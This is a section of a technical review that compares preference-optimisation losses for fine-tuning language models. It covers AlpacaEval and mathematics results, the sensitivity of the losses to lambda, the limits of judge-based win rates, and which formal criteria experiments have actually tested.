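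Switching from the original one-stage loss to the two-stage version raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. DPO scored 23.4%. The same change raised ASFT from 14.5% to 16.4%. In a second set-up, tuning $\lambda$ instead of leaving it at 1 added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

By one formal criterion, ORPO should have become worse, because it lost the likelihood term that helps protect winners from displacement.

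The table gives the tuned results for Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the UltraChat dialogues and then trained on UltraFeedback. The scores are length-controlled win rates in per cent.

| Loss | Type | Settings in the grid | Best $\lambda$ | Best score | Mean of best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 0.003 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 0.001 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 1.0 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
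| ORPO, two-stage | Pairwise | 24 | 0.5 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO-zero | Single-response | 28 | 0.003 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | Single-response | 36 | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Single-response | 24 | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| ASFT, two-stage | Single-response | 24 | 0.1 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the winner's score and the loser's. A single-response loss also has terms for each score on its own. Cal-DPO, for example, adds two squared errors to a DPO-like term. One pulls the winner's log-ratio to the reference towards $1/(2\lambda)$, and the other pulls the loser's towards $-1/(2\lambda)$.

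Every pairwise loss beat every single-response loss, by 5.1 points on average. If the labels "pairwise" and "single-response" were assigned at random, a split this clean would occur one time in 70. The same separation appeared on ArenaHard, another benchmark judged by a model, and with Mistral 7B. The separation was unclear for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, all eight losses won between 87% and 93% of comparisons.

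Results were similar on mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked without a judge. For Qwen 2.5 14B, average accuracy was 31.5% to 32.8% with the pairwise losses and 30.8% to 31.0% with the other losses. For the 7B model, the two groups' accuracy ranges overlapped.

At 8B, the single-response losses had larger tuning grids, which gave them more chances of a high score, so a lack of tuning effort does not explain the gap. However, three of them did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, so an even lower rate might have helped.

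### What the tuned settings imply for the criteria

The scores of the four pairwise losses differ by at most 1.4 points, which is too little to rank them when each score has a standard error of about 0.8. The formal criteria do separate them clearly, because only IPO has a finite minimum with one label per pair, and only DPO and IPO bring the policy back to the reference as $\lambda$ grows.

The tuned values of $\lambda$ may explain why this makes so little difference. At $\lambda = 0.001$, IPO's target for the log-ratio gap is 500, which is finite but too large to constrain training much. When the gap reaches 100, the gradient of IPO's loss with respect to the gap is still 80% of its initial size, and DPO's at $\lambda = 0.003$ is 85%, so the two losses behave almost the same way in this range.

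Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the advantage of pairwise losses to how training uses the network's capacity. Adding the same amount to both responses' scores usually changes a single-response loss but not a pairwise one, so training with a single-response loss uses some capacity to adjust the average score for each prompt. They tested this explanation on networks with one to eight hidden units, using artificial data in which half the prompts had higher scores than the rest. The pairwise losses had a clear advantage with three hidden units and none with more than four.

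This explanation is hard to reconcile with the work on displacement, which treats the same freedom as a fault because it lets the winner and loser both lose probability. It also fits the tuned runs less well than the artificial ones, which fixed $\lambda$ at 1. Suppose the log-ratios of the winner and loser have fallen to −50 and −100. At its tuned $\lambda$, Cal-DPO then pushes only about 10% harder on the winner than on the loser, and APO-zero only about 2% harder. Both therefore behave nearly like pairwise losses unless the log-ratios become much larger. The evidence for the measured gap is convincing, but its cause is still unclear.

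The score is not always secondary, although Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that it is. They also tried $f$-DPO with the forward KL divergence, which had a slightly better preservation trade-off than DPO in the two-response example. On the mathematics problems, its pairwise version reached 26.7% at 7B and 28.4% at 14B, below all four single-response losses in the table. The likely reason is its score, the negative inverse of the probability ratio. When a response's log-probability falls by 10, that score drops to about −22,000 before multiplication by $\lambda$, so a moderate displacement can outweigh everything else in the loss.

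### Comparisons from 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports experiments on Qwen 2.5 models trained on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The main experiment compared DPO with 19 other losses at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. None beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2% against DPO's 49.8%.

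This result is weaker evidence that the losses perform equally than it seems. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and Li corrected for 19 tests, so a loss had to beat DPO by roughly six points to count as better. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points and DPO-Positive's lead of 3.9 were too small. A software fault also gave many runs the same data order regardless of random seed, and for 12 of the losses, all five runs ended with the same training loss value. After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods three times each. IPO then scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, a difference several times larger than the variation between runs. Plain fine-tuning on correct solutions scored higher than both, at 54.4%.

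SimPO's poor result probably reflects its settings. Li used $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, which asks for the winner's average log-probability per token to exceed the loser's by 5. The values that Meng and colleagues recommend ask for a difference of between 0.2 and 0.75. Still, with the same settings at 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first:

| Method | 1.5B, after the fix | 7B |
|---|---|---|
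| Fine-tuning only | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Part of SimPO's lead at 7B came from formatting, since its score was 4.9 points lower when the grader accepted answers in any format. The larger models also used small adapters instead of full training, but in a check at 3B this made little difference. Whatever the cause of the reversal, rankings on a small model don't reliably predict rankings on a larger one.

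Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, compared their own method with ten older ones on Llama 3 8B and the newer Qwen3-8B. They used the same two datasets as Gorbatovski and colleagues, and their Llama model is closely related, so the two papers' results should be similar. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Qu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Qu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B |
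|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 10.3 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 19.7 | 16.8 |
| ORPO | 28.3 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| KTO | – | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| CPO | – | 11.2 | 16.5 |

IPO and ORPO range from slightly ahead of DPO to more than ten points behind it. No formal property of the losses can explain this range, apart from the changes Gorbatovski and colleagues made to ORPO. Differences in settings and training stages are a more plausible cause.

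Qu and colleagues' own method, LSC-DPO, scored highest in their comparison. It is a version of DPO that lowers $\lambda$ during training when the average of $\lambda h_\theta$ rises above a target, and raises $\lambda$ when the average falls below it. This stops the gradient from fading as the gap $h_\theta$ grows. LSC-DPO scored 22.7% on Llama 3 8B and 22.1% on Qwen3-8B, while predetermined schedules for $\lambda$ scored 19.1% to 20.3% on the Llama model. Its high score is curious given the formal criteria, because the method pushes $\lambda$ towards zero as the gap grows, and in that limit DPO's exact minimiser gives only one response.

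Two other comparisons also give little reason to abandon DPO. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, giving each algorithm the same tuning budget of three values for each of three settings. DPO and IPO were among the best, but this version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so the finding may not apply to fixed datasets. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently improve on DPO in a preliminary test on writing Amazon reviews.

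### How much the choice of λ matters

The useful range of $\lambda$ can be narrow, as an early sweep shows. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with five values of $\lambda$. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the winner a higher probability than the loser.

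| $\lambda$ | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2, win rate | Tulu 2, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | degenerate output | 68.0% |

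The usual setting of $\lambda$ at the time was 0.1, and both models did better with less regularisation, up to a point. The Mistral model performed best at 0.01, but at that setting the Tulu model was already worse than before DPO. Ranking accuracy kept improving as quality fell, so it would have been a poor basis for choosing $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues also report that DPO outperformed ORPO once they tuned DPO's $\lambda$, contrary to the published result.

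Newer studies disagree even on the direction in which to adjust it:

- In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), DPO on fresh responses did best at the lowest of five values between 0.002 and 0.1. Its peak rating from the judge that stood in for true quality was 1,122 Elo points, compared with about 378 at 0.1. On the usual Elo formula, the better model would win about 99% of direct comparisons.
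- *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) used pairs that the model had labelled itself, with much noise. Accuracy was 5.1% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 13.6% in the best run, which used $\lambda = 5$. Even that was worse than plain fine-tuning.
- *DiffCoT* (2026), a reasoning method that uses the DPO loss, varied $\lambda$ only between 0.05 and 0.2. Accuracy never fell more than 3 points below its value at 0.1.
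- In *Antislop* (2025), which trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid 1,000 overused expressions, $\lambda = 1$ kept the loss of writing quality under 1% but removed only about three quarters of the expressions. Lower values damaged the writing markedly.

Label noise could partly explain the conflict, because a small $\lambda$ lets the model learn more from the labels, including any mistakes in them. The results also depend on when training stops. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) found that higher values of $\lambda$ made DPO training more stable but could lower its best score. SimPO behaved similarly on mathematics problems. A run at $\lambda = 10$ collapsed later than one at $\lambda = 2$ but peaked slightly lower, although the two runs also used different learning rates.

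The best $\lambda$ depends on the task even for a single loss. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches, DPO's best $\lambda$ was 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, 0.05 for summaries with the 3B model, and 0.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics. SimPO is harder to tune because it has a second setting, the target margin, which interacts with the first. *ξ-DPO* (2026) proposes replacing both with a single threshold, set from the distribution of reward gaps before training.

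Tuning a single method often changes its score by more than the gap between methods. DPO's scores on Mistral differ by 3.9 points between the best and worst values of $\lambda$, whereas the scores of the four tuned pairwise losses on Llama 3.1 8B differ by 1.4. ORPO ranks first among those four by its best setting but last by the mean of its best three, because its next two settings average 24.4%. The main difference between methods that exceeds this variation is the gap of about 5 points between pairwise and single-response losses at 8B.

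### What a win rate can show

Win rates usually come from a model acting as judge, and the judge makes mistakes. Spangher and colleagues estimated that theirs was right 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a model that was better on 60% of prompts would appear to win only 54%. With the 200 prompts they used, the standard error is 3.5 points, so that lead would be hard to distinguish from chance. Using more prompts would reduce the sampling error but not any systematic bias in the judge.

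The best-known bias is towards long answers, and correcting for it can change how methods rank. On Qwen3-8B, Qu and colleagues report that CPO has a higher raw win rate than DPO (14.5% against 13.1%) but a lower length-controlled one (16.5% against 17.2%). According to Liu and colleagues, the length-controlled ranking of models has a correlation of 0.98 with one based on votes by human users. This is good evidence that the score separates strong models from weak ones, but not that a one-point difference between two losses reflects what people prefer.

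Repetition can also inflate a score. Spangher and colleagues had some models that received high rewards after collapsing to near-identical outputs, and they detected this only by comparing the rewards with win rates. Win rates don't measure variety, even when they are accurate.

Results can also depend on when training stops. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one pass over the preference data in the preference stage. In Pipano and colleagues' experiment, DPO declined after the first pass, so a benchmark at that point cannot show whether a loss would remain stable with longer training.

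A new method is usually tuned more carefully than the methods it is compared with. *GAW-PO* (2026) set IPO's $\lambda$ to 0.1, the value DPO used, on the grounds that the original IPO paper has no recipe for language models. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' search on Llama 3.1 8B, the best value for IPO was a hundred times smaller. Even when every method gets an equal search, choosing the best of many runs by its benchmark score makes that score too optimistic.

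### Which criteria experiments have measured

Displacement can be measured most directly, by tracking the winners' log-probabilities, as researchers have done for most of the losses discussed here. The closest practical test of the coverage guarantees is whether the win rate declines over several passes. The voting axioms fall between these two in how directly they have been tested, because Holliday and colleagues mostly computed violations from real rankings instead of measuring them in trained models.

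For interpolation, the measurements on language models assess variety, such as the share of distinct words. They can show that one model repeats itself less than another, but not that its answers follow the proportions in $\pi^*$. Testing the proportions would require many labels for each pair and answers short enough to count. So far, the evidence that a loss reaches $\pi^*$ at small $\lambda$ comes from proofs and the three-response example.

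Preservation has also been tested directly in only one experiment, on two artificial prompts. The closest evidence from real models comes from Li's 1.5B models, where mathematics training changed the average score on three general benchmarks by less than 0.3 points under every loss tested, including losses that provably fail the preservation criterion. But the criterion concerns prompts that are in the preference data and on which people disagree, while the benchmark questions were not in that data and have one right answer each.

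None of the broad comparisons above includes EXPO, χPO or SquaredPO, the losses whose designs follow most closely from formal criteria. Results for these three losses come from the papers that proposed them or from papers that proposed a competing loss.
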